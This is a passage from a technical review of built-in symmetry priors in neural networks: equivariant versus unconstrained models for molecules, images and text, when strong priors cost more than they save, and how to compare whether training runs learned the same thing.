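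With ten times the computation, the best size for the unconstrained model roughly doubled, while the best size for the equivariant model grew nearly fivefold. Brehmer and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the geometric objects make free fall very easy to represent, so a tiny equivariant network already does well. Predicting collisions precisely needs ordinary computation, which the prior helps less with. If this is right, the benefit of a prior depends on which part of a problem is still causing errors.

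### A better exponent for forces between atoms

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh studied interatomic potentials, functions that give the energy of an arrangement of atoms (invariant to rotation) and the force on each atom (equivariant). Calculating these energies and forces from quantum mechanics is slow, so chemists train networks to approximate them.

The training set had 34 million samples, and each model saw each sample once. All four networks in the main comparison pass messages between nearby atoms, but they handle geometry in different ways:

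- The unconstrained network receives the raw arrows from each atom to its neighbours and can do anything with them.
- MC-EGNN keeps a set of arrows for each atom and updates them in a way that respects rotation.
- GemNet-OC works from distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change, and each of its messages depends on four atoms rather than two.
- eSEN uses higher-order tensors, which describe how a quantity varies with direction in finer detail than an arrow can.

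| Network | Compute exponent | Data exponent | Reduction in error from 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.142 | 0.31 | 28% |
| MC-EGNN | 0.173 | 0.39 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | 0.255 | 0.50 | 44% |
| eSEN | 0.403 | 0.75 | 60% |

To halve its error, the unconstrained network needs about 130 times as much computation, while eSEN needs less than six times as much. On the fitted curves, the unconstrained network has 1.3 times eSEN's error at $10^{15}$ FLOPs and 4.4 times at $10^{17}$. The exponents for model size rise in the same order, from 0.28 to 0.82. The exponents of the unconstrained network and eSEN also differed greatly in a smaller experiment with more varied molecules, including metal complexes and biomolecules.

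Ngo and Ravanbakhsh then tested whether an unconstrained network could get the same benefit from its training. They added a symmetry penalty, a term in the loss that measures the network's error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The data exponent rose slightly, the size exponent fell, and the compute exponent stayed the same. The network had to process six versions of every molecule, so its curve shifted toward more compute. They tried only one simple penalty, so another might do better. Averaging the network's predictions over many rotations at test time gave a small improvement that soon levelled off and left the size exponent unchanged.

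They also trained on 1% of the data for 100 epochs. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted, meaning it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones. With augmentation, it followed the same power law as with fresh data. This agrees with Brehmer and colleagues' finding that augmentation can make up for a shortage of examples. But in this experiment, the gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN kept growing with compute.

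It is less clear that symmetry itself produces the better exponents. MC-EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotational symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. Raising eSEN's highest tensor order from 2 to 4 improved the exponent further, although both versions respect the same symmetry. How richly a network can describe geometry must also matter. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that rotations have only three dimensions, while a molecule of $n$ atoms has about $3n$, so removing the rotations hardly simplifies the problem. They call for a theory to explain the change in exponent.

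The models were also small by current standards because each had to fit on a single graphics processor (GPU). The largest eSEN had 3.7 million weights, and the largest unconstrained network had 79 million.

### Unconstrained models that keep up

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, found that unconstrained networks have not fallen far behind. They should have by now if eSEN's steeper curve continued indefinitely. The team's network, PET, applies a transformer to each atom's neighbourhood. It learns rotational symmetry from augmented data instead of enforcing it. It still builds in locality and the symmetries for shifting a structure and reordering its atoms, which the team estimates would take far too many augmented copies to learn.

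A version of PET with 730 million weights, trained on three large materials databases, did about as well as the best openly available models on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable crystals. Its F1 score, which combines the share of stable materials it found with the share of its picks that were stable, was 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN. Its error in predicting how well materials conduct heat was 0.119, the lowest of the five models compared. The next lowest was 0.125, and eSEN's was 0.170. These scores come from averaging predictions over a set of rotations at test time. Without the averaging, only the accuracy of the predicted crystal geometries fell substantially.

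On SPICE, a separate benchmark of small molecules and peptides, Bigi and colleagues compare small and large versions of PET and eSEN. The small PET had a lower energy error than the small eSEN on three of seven groups of molecules, and a lower force error on only one. The large PET had a lower energy error than the large eSEN on all seven groups, and a lower force error on five. One would expect this pattern if the prior's advantage disappeared with scale. But two sizes are too few to establish a scaling law, and the versions were not matched in their number of weights. PET also trained for three times as many epochs as eSEN, although the team thinks, based on how fast the two run, that their training took about the same amount of computation.

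Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, removed still more structure by giving an ordinary transformer the raw coordinates of the atoms, with no list of neighbours and no built-in rotational symmetry. With a billion weights, it predicted energies and forces about as accurately as a network that builds in physical structure, given the same data and training computation. In its early layers, attention between atoms dropped steeply at distances of around 6 to 12 ångströms. Designers of conventional networks usually choose a cutoff in the same range by hand, so the transformer had learned a form of locality that those networks build in.

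### What could reconcile the results

These studies differ in their tasks and in the unconstrained models they use. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic message-passing network with five layers because deeper versions did worse, while their equivariant networks kept improving up to 12 layers or more. They also tried a plain transformer on raw coordinates, but it stopped improving almost at once. Kreiman and colleagues got a similar design to work by training it first on energies and forces sorted into coarse bins, then on the exact values. The transformer in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiment therefore probably failed more because of how they trained it than because of limits on what such a network can learn. Their exponent of 0.142 comes from one unconstrained network, and a better one might have a steeper curve.

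Training time also matters. Bigi and colleagues say that unconstrained models need more passes through the data because they have to learn the symmetry, so a comparison after one pass will favour the equivariant model. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Ngo and Ravanbakhsh saw the gap grow over 100 epochs too.

In fact, learning the symmetry seems to be quick. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, worked out how much of a model's error comes from treating rotated copies of a molecule differently. The method has four steps:

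1. Rotate the molecule by a random rotation $T$, run the network $f$ on it, and rotate the output back. This gives the prediction $T^{-1}f(Tx)$.
2. Repeat this for many rotations. A perfectly equivariant network gives the same prediction every time.
3. Average the predictions to get $\mu(x)$, which is perfectly equivariant even if the network isn't.
4. Split the total error into the error of the average and the scatter around it.

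For squared error the split is exact, just as it is for bias and variance:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|T^{-1}f(Tx) - y\|^2}_{\text{total error}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mu(x) - y\|^2}_{\text{error of the average}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|T^{-1}f(Tx) - \mu(x)\|^2}_{\text{error from broken symmetry}}$$

In three molecular tasks, the share of error from broken symmetry fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, which takes minutes. For predicting forces, it fell to about 0.1% with both 500 and 950,000 training examples. The share can rise again later. In a model that generates protein structures, the share was still about 6% at the worst noise level after a million steps.

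Shen and colleagues conclude that the choice of architecture is a trade-off. An unconstrained model's imperfect symmetry adds a small error, but an equivariant model is slower and harder to train. When building in the symmetry adds almost no computation or training difficulty, nearly everyone does it. For example, a transformer for unordered sets only has to omit position embeddings.

A penalty of 2% can't account for a factor of two in Brehmer and colleagues' experiment, let alone a factor of four in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's. Where equivariant networks have an advantage, it most likely comes mainly from the other term of the sum, the error of the average prediction. Their layers may represent geometry better, so that even the average prediction is closer to the truth. This would explain why averaging over rotations at test time hardly helped Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained network. It would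 also explain why a strong unconstrained design such as PET can catch up, since there may be other ways to represent geometry well.

A network that needs less computation may still train more slowly on real hardware. Shen and colleagues cite reports that equivariant networks run 10 to 100 times slower than unconstrained ones, partly because programmers have spent less time optimising them. In Brehmer and colleagues' experiments, two models with the same FLOP count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, and the equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently. A slowdown of that size would cancel most of its 13-fold saving in computation. However, when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time in GPU-hours on identical hardware, the networks with richer geometry still had the steeper curves. They chose eSEN partly because it avoids the most computationally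 demanding operations of earlier equivariant networks. How much a built-in symmetry slows a network therefore depends on the implementation, and can change without affecting what the network can learn.

### AlphaFold 3

The best-known move away from built-in symmetry is in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 2 built in equivariance to rotations and shifts when it predicted atom positions. AlphaFold 3 (2024) uses a transformer-based design for this step and learns the symmetry through data augmentation. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes this change as the most notable case of a wider trend in generative models for molecules and materials, which researchers justify by similar accuracy with less computation and simpler code. Some cite Sutton's bitter lesson directly. For example, *ADAPT* (2025), which introduces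 a transformer for predicting forces in materials, cites it as a reason to let the network learn rotations from data.

In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, Chaitanya Joshi (2025) attributes the trend largely to hardware. GPUs are very fast at multiplying large dense matrices, which is most of a transformer's computation, and much slower at the specialised operations of equivariant networks. A transformer can therefore train for many more steps in the same GPU time.

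Joshi also thinks the task matters. AlphaFold 3 produces structures by diffusion, starting from random positions and removing the noise step by step. It doesn't matter if rotating the noisy input leads to a different structure, as long as both structures are physically possible. A simulation of moving atoms, however, needs forces that vary smoothly and consistently, and there Joshi still favoured equivariant networks in 2025. Bigi and colleagues' later results weaken the case for equivariance in simulations. Erik Bekkers, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, disputed Joshi's view of diffusion, responding that in his group's experiments equivariant diffusion models scaled better than unconstrained ones with the same number of weights. Joshi answered that computation or training time would be a more practical basis for comparison.

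AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without this prior. It isn't a controlled test of the prior's value, because its designers also changed much else, including the range of molecules it covers.

### Images and text

Photographs lack the exact symmetries of molecules, so the debate about images has concerned the locality and weight sharing of convolutional networks. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer and compared it with convolutional networks. It was less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about 1.3 million photographs, but more accurate after training on 300 million. Many readers took this as a clear example of a built-in advantage that disappears as data grows.

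Later work qualified both parts of that account. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, reached competitive accuracy with a transformer trained on the smaller data set alone, using heavy augmentation and a better training procedure. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images and matched the published results of Vision Transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. The convolutional prior did not hold networks back at the largest scale they tested. Much of the original difference, with both small and large data sets, seems to have come from training methods and budgets.

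For text, the BabyLM Challenge compares ways of training language models on scarce data. Entrants use at most 100 million words, which is closer to what a child hears than to the trillions of words used to train commercial models. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winner among the 2024 round's 31 submissions was GPT-BERT, a transformer trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. That is mainly a change to the training objective, although the best submissions as a group also changed the data and the architecture. Submissions' average scores rose strongly with training compute, even though all had the same word limit. The contest doesn't vary the architecture on its own, so it can't be used to measure how much a linguistic prior would save.

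## When does a strong prior cost more than it saves?

A strong prior can do harm in three ways. The network's hypothesis class may exclude the function it should learn, as in Adly's wrong-group control. The constrained network may be harder to train, even if its class includes that function. The operations that enforce the constraint may also be slow.

### When the assumed symmetry is false

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) sorts built-in symmetries by how they relate to the task, using handwritten digits as an example. A classifier might be built to give an image the same label after a half turn. This symmetry is correct for 0, which is still a 0 upside down, but incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9. For 4 it is extrinsic, meaning that it concerns inputs that never occur, because an upside-down 4 isn't a digit.

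An incorrect symmetry sets a minimum error, because an invariant classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label. At best, it picks the most common label and gets the rest wrong. Suppose a digit classifier is invariant to 180° rotation, all ten digits are equally common, and every 6 turned upside down is an equally likely 9. The classifier then gets at least half of the 6s and 9s wrong, or 10% of all digits.

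An invariant model must predict the same number for every input in an orbit. Its best prediction is the average of the true values in that orbit, so its minimum average squared error there is their variance. If the true values at the four quarter turns are 10, 11, 12 and 11, the best prediction is 11 and the average squared error can't fall below 0.5. A symmetry that is only slightly wrong therefore adds little error, and may still be worth building in if data are scarce.

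*Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (Michaeli, Maron and Soudry, 2026) includes a task with only approximate symmetry, in which networks predict how simulated smoke will move over 20 time steps. The places where smoke enters and the directions of the buoyant force are the same after a quarter turn, but the strength of the force depends on where the smoke enters. On later parts of the simulations, a strictly equivariant network had an error of 0.812, compared with 0.794 for RSteer, a network that can depart from the symmetry. The gap is about 2%, not much more than the variation between the strict network's three seeds.

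Even that small gap may come more from training than from the hypothesis class. A third network broke the symmetry during training but was strictly equivariant again at test time, and its error was 0.798.

### When the constraint makes training harder

To break the symmetry temporarily, Michaeli and colleagues add a signal $p$ to the input that marks position or direction and doesn't move when the input is transformed. The network $f$ then computes

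$$h_\lambda(x) = f(x, \lambda p)$$

While $\lambda$ is above zero, the network can respond to orientation, so its hypothesis class is larger. $\lambda$ falls to zero during training, which restores exact equivariance.

The added training signal helped VN-PointNet most, raising its accuracy from 67.5% to 79.6%. VN-PointNet is a rotation-equivariant network that classifies objects from points on their surfaces. After training, it can represent the same functions with or without the signal, so the gain must come from better training. An older method, which adds unconstrained layers during training and then removes them, reached 74.0% but made each epoch 3.5 times as long, while the signal made each epoch only about 1% longer. Neither method made much difference to a stronger network that already scored 88.3%.

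A strong prior can lower accuracy by making training harder or by assuming something false about the data, and a test on photographs gives a rough comparison of the two effects. The test used a network invariant to shifts in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite one, which doesn't happen in real photographs. Its accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 71.1% when the symmetry was broken only during training and 71.4% when it was left broken. By this measure, harder training lowered accuracy by 0.5 points and the wrong assumption by 0.3, though the test used only two seeds. On shifted photographs, the network that kept the broken symmetry fell to 70.3%, while the one that restored it stayed at 71.1%.

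Xie and Smidt (2025) prove in *A Tale of Two Symmetries* that a correct constraint can create false minima, where training stops even though the same hypothesis class contains a better solution. In their example, three inputs connect to three hidden units, and the network has to treat every ordering of the inputs alike. These connections therefore have only two free weights, $\theta_1$ from each input to its own hidden unit and $\theta_2$ from each input to the other two.

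- If $\theta_1 = \theta_2$, the three hidden units have identical incoming weights. They receive identical updates and stay identical from then on.
- Training in small steps therefore can't cross from $\theta_1 > \theta_2$ to $\theta_1 < \theta_2$, or back.
- If the best solution is on one side and training starts on the other, it ends at a false minimum.

The exact boundary depends on how one scales the two weights, but there is always one. Xie and Smidt let a network reach such a minimum and then removed the constraint. The loss started falling again. The network became less equivariant for a while, then fully equivariant again, and ended with the ideal weights in a different order. These networks are small enough to train on a laptop, and Xie and Smidt don't yet know when removing the constraint will work.

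### When exactness is expensive

Specialised equivariant layers can be slow, as the molecular comparisons showed. Averaging an ordinary network's outputs over transformed copies, as Adly did, also takes a lot of computation if the symmetry must be exact. In *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2025) prove that, under standard conditions, the computation needed for exact symmetry grows in proportion to the size of the group, while approximate symmetry needs computation that grows only with the logarithm of that size.

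A strong prior can add development time as well as computing time. Lippmann and Hamprecht point out that the time people spend developing and debugging a model is often the main bottleneck, and equivariant networks have less standardised training recipes.

### Counting the copies

Bigi and colleagues estimate how hard it would be for networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms to learn a symmetry instead of having it built in. They assume that the energy changes substantially when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström (Å), and count how many transformed copies of a structure would cover each symmetry at that resolution.

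| Symmetry | Calculation | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting a repeating cell 10 Å wide | $(10/0.1)^3$ | 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | $30!$ | about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Rotating a neighbourhood of radius 4 Å | $4\pi \cdot 4^2 / 0.1^2$ | about 20,000 |
| Inverting the structure through a point | original and inverted copy | 2 |

The estimate suggests building in a symmetry if learning it would take too many copies and enforcing it takes little computation. Learning the symmetry is worth considering if the number of copies is manageable and exact layers are slow. Current practice mostly fits this rule. Nearly all modern networks for atoms enforce symmetry under reordering, which only requires adding up contributions from neighbours. They also enforce symmetry under shifts, which takes almost no computation once the network uses only the relative positions of nearby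 atoms. Several recent networks learn rotational symmetry, and some don't enforce inversion symmetry.

The figure for rotations is probably too low, though. It counts the places where one atom could sit on a sphere of radius 4 Å, but the other atoms can still turn around the line from the center to that atom. At the same resolution, this multiplies the count by about 250, to about 5 million, which is more than the figure for shifts. So the number of copies alone can't explain why designers build in shifts but leave rotations to be learned.

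Bigi and colleagues give other reasons. A large data set already contains similar neighbourhoods in many orientations, which serve as some of the rotated copies, and test-time averaging can remove much of the remaining error. A structure that doesn't repeat can be shifted any distance, so no finite set of copies covers every shift, and a network that learned shifts from data would fail at coordinates outside its training range.

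Energy conservation fits the rule less well. A simulation conserves energy only if its forces are the slopes of a single energy function, so that moving atom A changes the force on atom B in the same way that moving B changes the force on A. For 30 atoms, 8,010 numbers describing these changes have to match in pairs, and the team knows of no simple augmentation that teaches this. Some networks still predict forces directly, without guaranteeing energy conservation, because this makes them two to three times faster. Users can correct the resulting errors by occasionally taking a step with energy-conserving forces. A prior that is hard to learn can therefore be worth dropping if enforcing it is slow and the errors from dropping it are easy to correct.

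### What a plain transformer learns from a few copies

Bigi and colleagues' count does not distinguish between networks, but some architectures learn a given symmetry more easily than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a small transformer to classify shapes made of points. It had two blocks, with one attention head in each, and no position embeddings. One data set had five classes that differed in properties that no stretching or shearing can change, such as the number of holes. The other was ModelNet10, which has ten kinds of household object. They varied how many transformed copies of each shape the network saw, then measured its accuracy on newly transformed shapes and how much its predictions changed under the transformation.

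Single transformations that preserve angles (shifts, rotations and changes of scale) were the easiest to learn, and combinations of them were harder. Transformations that distort angles, such as shearing, were the hardest, and accuracy on them stayed lower even with many copies. On ModelNet10, rotations took more copies than shifts or changes of scale.

This order differs from the one in Bigi and colleagues' table, where shifts need more copies than rotations. But recognising a chair requires much less precision than calculating an energy, and the training and test shifts in this comparison came from the same limited range. When the team tested transformations larger than those in training, shifts became the hardest of the three, as Bigi and colleagues' argument would suggest. The transformer still handled shifts better than two other networks for point sets. Neither study's network had to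 learn to handle reordering, because both architectures have that built in.

Looking inside the trained transformers, the team found a different mechanism for each of the easy symmetries:

- **Rotation.** Attention scores have the form $x_i^\top B x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two points and $B$ combines the query and key weights. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the points' inner product, which rotation doesn't change. The learned $B$ need not be exactly of this form, because attention depends only on differences between scores. After training with 16 rotated copies per shape, the attention patterns hardly changed when a shape turned.
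- **Shift.** Most tokens attended to the same landmark point, and the layer's output tended to oppose its input, as it would if the network were subtracting the landmark. Positions 3, 5 and 9 become 0, 2 and 6 relative to the first point, and so do 13, 15 and 19. The subtraction needs the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Without that connection, the network couldn't be both accurate and invariant.
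- **Scale.** Layer normalisation rescales each token's activity to a standard size. The residual connection lets some of the original scale through, but the attention output was large enough to swamp it.

An architecture can favour a symmetry without enforcing it. Transformers may do well with augmented scientific data partly because shifts and rotations are common in such data. However, the evidence comes from small networks and point clouds, and the team hasn't yet altered the mechanisms in the full networks to confirm that they cause the invariance.

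### Breaking a symmetry on purpose

In *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) compare priors of different strength within one architecture, Rapidash. They can switch rotational symmetry on or off and supply extra information that breaks it, without changing the rest of the design. One task is to label the parts of objects, such as the legs of a chair. All the training objects face the same way, so a network doesn't need rotational symmetry to do well. The scores are the percentage overlap between predicted and true parts.

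| Version of Rapidash | Usual orientation | Random orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant to rotations | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| Equivariant, with a reference frame as extra input | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| Surface directions as plain numbers, breaking the symmetry | 85.5 | 42.9 |
| No built-in rotational symmetry | 85.2 | 31.6 |

Strict equivariance lowers performance by about one point when objects are in their usual orientation, but without it, performance collapses when the objects are rotated. Giving the network a reference frame, a set of arrows marking which way the object faces, avoids both problems. The frame turns with the object, so the network can use the orientation and still treat rotated copies consistently.

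Supplying a frame works only if the frame is right. Michaeli and colleagues tested a version of Rapidash with a frame on object classification, and rotated the objects without updating the frame. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 14.8%, while the strictly equivariant version stayed near 84%.

The symmetry helped much more on tasks where orientation is arbitrary. In predicting a molecule's dipole moment, the equivariant version had an error of 10.4, compared with 22.1 for the version without rotational symmetry. Longer training didn't close this gap, and adding channels, which let a network store more numbers per point, didn't consistently close such gaps either. However, the equivariant version took about ten times as long per epoch.

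A prior can also be too strong when its symmetry is correct. One version of Rapidash uses only the distances between points. It respects rotation, but its dipole error was 17.4 because it has no direct access to directions. On a task that predicts how a person will move, its error was above 100, compared with 5.4 for the version that represents directions. Distances stay the same when the person turns, so the output can't turn either. Extra information didn't always help the directional version on this task. Absolute positions raised its error to 8.1, and a reference frame alone raised it slightly, to 5.7.

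### When simple functions are the wrong default

A soft prior can also be wrong. Standard networks tend to fit their data with simple functions, even though they can represent complicated ones. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues looked for tasks where this preference hurts. They measured a function's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training inputs.

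Earlier work had traced much of the preference to ReLU, so the team replaced it with an activation function learned for each task. An inner loop trained a network with the function fixed. An outer loop adjusted the function to reduce the error on held-out data, starting again each time with new weights and a new split of the data. The function consisted of straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points, so it could be smooth, jagged or periodic.

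For classifying images, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. Starting from ReLU, the search found a smooth variant very similar to one designers already use. But when the network had to output the class number as a quantity, learned activation functions clearly improved accuracy on the same images, and the networks computed more complex functions.

The preference also hurt on spreadsheet data, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Across 16 data sets, ordinary fully connected networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds, but networks with learned activation functions matched the trees. In modular arithmetic, networks with learned activation functions reached high test accuracy about ten times faster. A single activation function learned on 22 such algorithmic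 tasks averaged 61.5% of the best result on each, compared with 19.9% for ReLU, although it was tested on the same tasks it was learned on.

A bias toward simplicity can also lead a network to rely on the wrong feature. In another test, each training image paired a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network used only the digit, and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function learned for the purpose made the network rely more on the photograph, but with enough training the network again depended mainly on the digit.

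### Softer places to put a prior

A designer who is unsure whether a symmetry holds can let training determine how strictly the network enforces it. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) treats equivariance as a constraint that can adapt during training. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) learns from the data how far to relax the symmetry in each layer, since the best amount differs between models and tasks.

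Another option is to leave the architecture alone and put the prior in the initial weights. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, did this with meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly. From initial weights $\theta$, the network takes one step on a task's training examples:

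$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ holds a separate step size for each weight, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Meta-learning adjusts $\theta$ and $\alpha$ so that $\theta'$ has low error on the task's test examples, averaged over many tasks.

The team meta-trained 430 models: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time. In the simplest experiment, a network had to work out a logical rule, such as "red and not striped", from five labelled objects. Networks that started from random weights averaged 64% to 73% accuracy after 200 training steps, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects were pictures or strings of bits, while those that started from meta-trained weights averaged 82% to 86% after a single step.

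A harder experiment used handwritten characters from many alphabets. The networks had to tell 20 new characters apart after seeing five examples of each, so guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Architecture | Random weights, 200 steps | Learned weights, 1 step | Learned from ancient alphabets only, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
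| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

With learned weights, the transformer nearly matched the convolutional network, and even the fully connected network outperformed a convolutional network with random weights. The LSTM still did badly. When the meta-training tasks came only from ancient alphabets, the convolutional network lost about 5 points and the transformer 34. Unlike locality and weight sharing, which apply to any alphabet, learned weights depend on the tasks that produced them.

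Learned weights did worst when the new tasks were unlike the old ones. The networks had to infer the function "remainder after dividing by $m$" from noisy examples. After meta-training on odd values of $m$ up to 39, they did fairly well on even ones, with squared errors between about 0.8 and 2.5. After meta-training on values from 1 to 20, their errors on values from 21 to 40 were all above 50. Even with an example for every input, one step from the learned weights left each architecture with worse results than one step from random weights. One LSTM's plotted outputs still resembled the curves for the smaller divisors, although the examples clearly fit a different function.

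## How can one tell whether two training runs learned the same thing?

Two runs of one architecture on the same data usually have different random seeds, which give them different initial weights and data orders. Graphics processors also add variation because they round sums slightly differently from run to run.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied these sources one at a time and trained a small convolutional network 100 times on CIFAR-10 for each. All the sources had about the same effect. Accuracy stayed close to 90%, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point. But two runs disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images, even when they differed only in hardware arithmetic. Two networks with independent errors would disagree on about 19%, so the runs shared some mistakes, but far from all.

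Summers and Dinneen changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. After three epochs, the original network was 31% accurate and the altered one was 41% accurate, although both finished at about 90%. Over many runs, this change caused roughly as much variation between runs as any other source. Training amplifies small differences, so their source has little effect on how much the runs vary.

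Language models also vary between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million weights in sets of five. The standard deviation of loss within a set was 0.0076 when only the initial weights differed, 0.0072 when only the data order differed, and 0.0082 when both did. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion weights differed greatly in benchmark accuracy, even when they all saw the data in the same order.

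### Levels of agreement

Repeatability is the degree to which independent training runs learn the same thing, and it depends on the level at which one compares them.

| Level | Two runs agree if |
|---|---|
| Test score | their average error on held-out data is the same |
| Outputs | they give the same answer to each held-out input |
| Unfamiliar inputs | they also give the same answers to inputs unlike the training data |
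| Representations | their internal activity has the same structure |
| Mechanisms | they compute their answers by the same steps |
| Weights | every connection has the same weight |

Two runs with identical weights agree at every other level, but agreement at a weaker level guarantees little about the stronger ones. Summers and Dinneen's runs agreed on test score but not on outputs. In the puzzle with 19 numbers, $f_1$ and $f_2$ agree at 4, 8 and 11 but not at 0. Two networks can also agree on every possible input while having different weights.

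### Swapping two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2), \quad y = 4h_1 - 5h_2$$

For the input $(1, 1)$, the hidden units output 3 and 2, and the network outputs $12 - 10 = 2$. If we swap the two units along with their outgoing weights, the first computes $\text{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2)$, the second computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2)$, and $y = -5h_1 + 4h_2$. Every weight has changed, but the output is still 2, and the two networks have the same output for every other input too.

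This is the permutation symmetry of hidden units. A layer of ten units has $10!$ orderings, about 3.6 million, that all compute the same function. Two runs could learn the same function in the same way and still look unrelated in a weight-by-weight comparison. Averaging their weights can also produce a network that no longer computes that function. In the example, both averaged units compute $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 + 0.5x_2)$ with an outgoing weight of $-0.5$, so the output for $(1, 1)$ is $-2.5$.

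Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) use this kind of averaging as a test in *The Butterfly Effect*. They mix two networks' weights in varying proportions and measure how far the mixed network's loss rises above the same mix of the two networks' own losses. They call the largest rise the barrier. They also measure the barrier after reordering one network's units to match the other's, because a difference in unit order can create a barrier by itself.

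They copied a partly trained network, altered one copy slightly, and trained both with the same data order and no other randomness. Altering a single weight early in training reliably led to a barrier between the two networks, but altering one later did not. Summers and Dinneen, however, found that accuracy varied almost as much among runs that were identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs as among runs that differed from the start. The two findings are compatible because networks without a barrier between them can still differ in accuracy, and because Summers and Dinneen's runs kept receiving different random choices after they separated.

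### Matching units one to one

The modern study of this question goes back to *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015). The team trained four convolutional networks on a large set of photographs, changing only the random initial weights. The accuracies were almost equal, from 58.65% to 58.84%, and the team asked whether the networks had also learned the same features.

They recorded how strongly each unit responded to each test photograph, then calculated the correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in the same layer of another. One method matched each unit with the unit it was most strongly correlated with in the other network, even if several units shared the same match. A stricter method allowed each unit to appear in only one pair.

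In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. So the networks shared many features, but each had some that no single unit in the other network reproduced. Matches were closest in the first layer and poorest in the fourth. The strict method sometimes did much worse than the loose one. Li, Yosinski and colleagues suggest this could happen if one network used six units to describe faces and another used five. The sixth unit would then have no partner, even though the two groups held the same information.

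### Comparing whole layers

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) deals with this problem by comparing combinations of units. It finds the weighted sum of one layer's units and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The similarity score is the average of these correlations. No invertible linear transformation of either representation, such as rotating or stretching it, changes the score.

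Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, gave more weight to the combinations of neurons that account for more of a layer's activity. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and five with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more similar to each other than those trained on shuffled labels were. The networks trained on shuffled labels were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on true labels. Wider networks also agreed more than narrow ones.

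CCA breaks down when a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs. Weighted sums of the units can then produce almost any pattern of responses, so even unrelated layers match perfectly. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' activity, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. Then

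$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is equivalent to listing how similar every pair of inputs is within each network, and then comparing the two lists.

Suppose run A has two units, whose responses to four images are $a = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $b = (1, -1, 1, -1)$. Run B has the same units, but the first responds three times as strongly. Then

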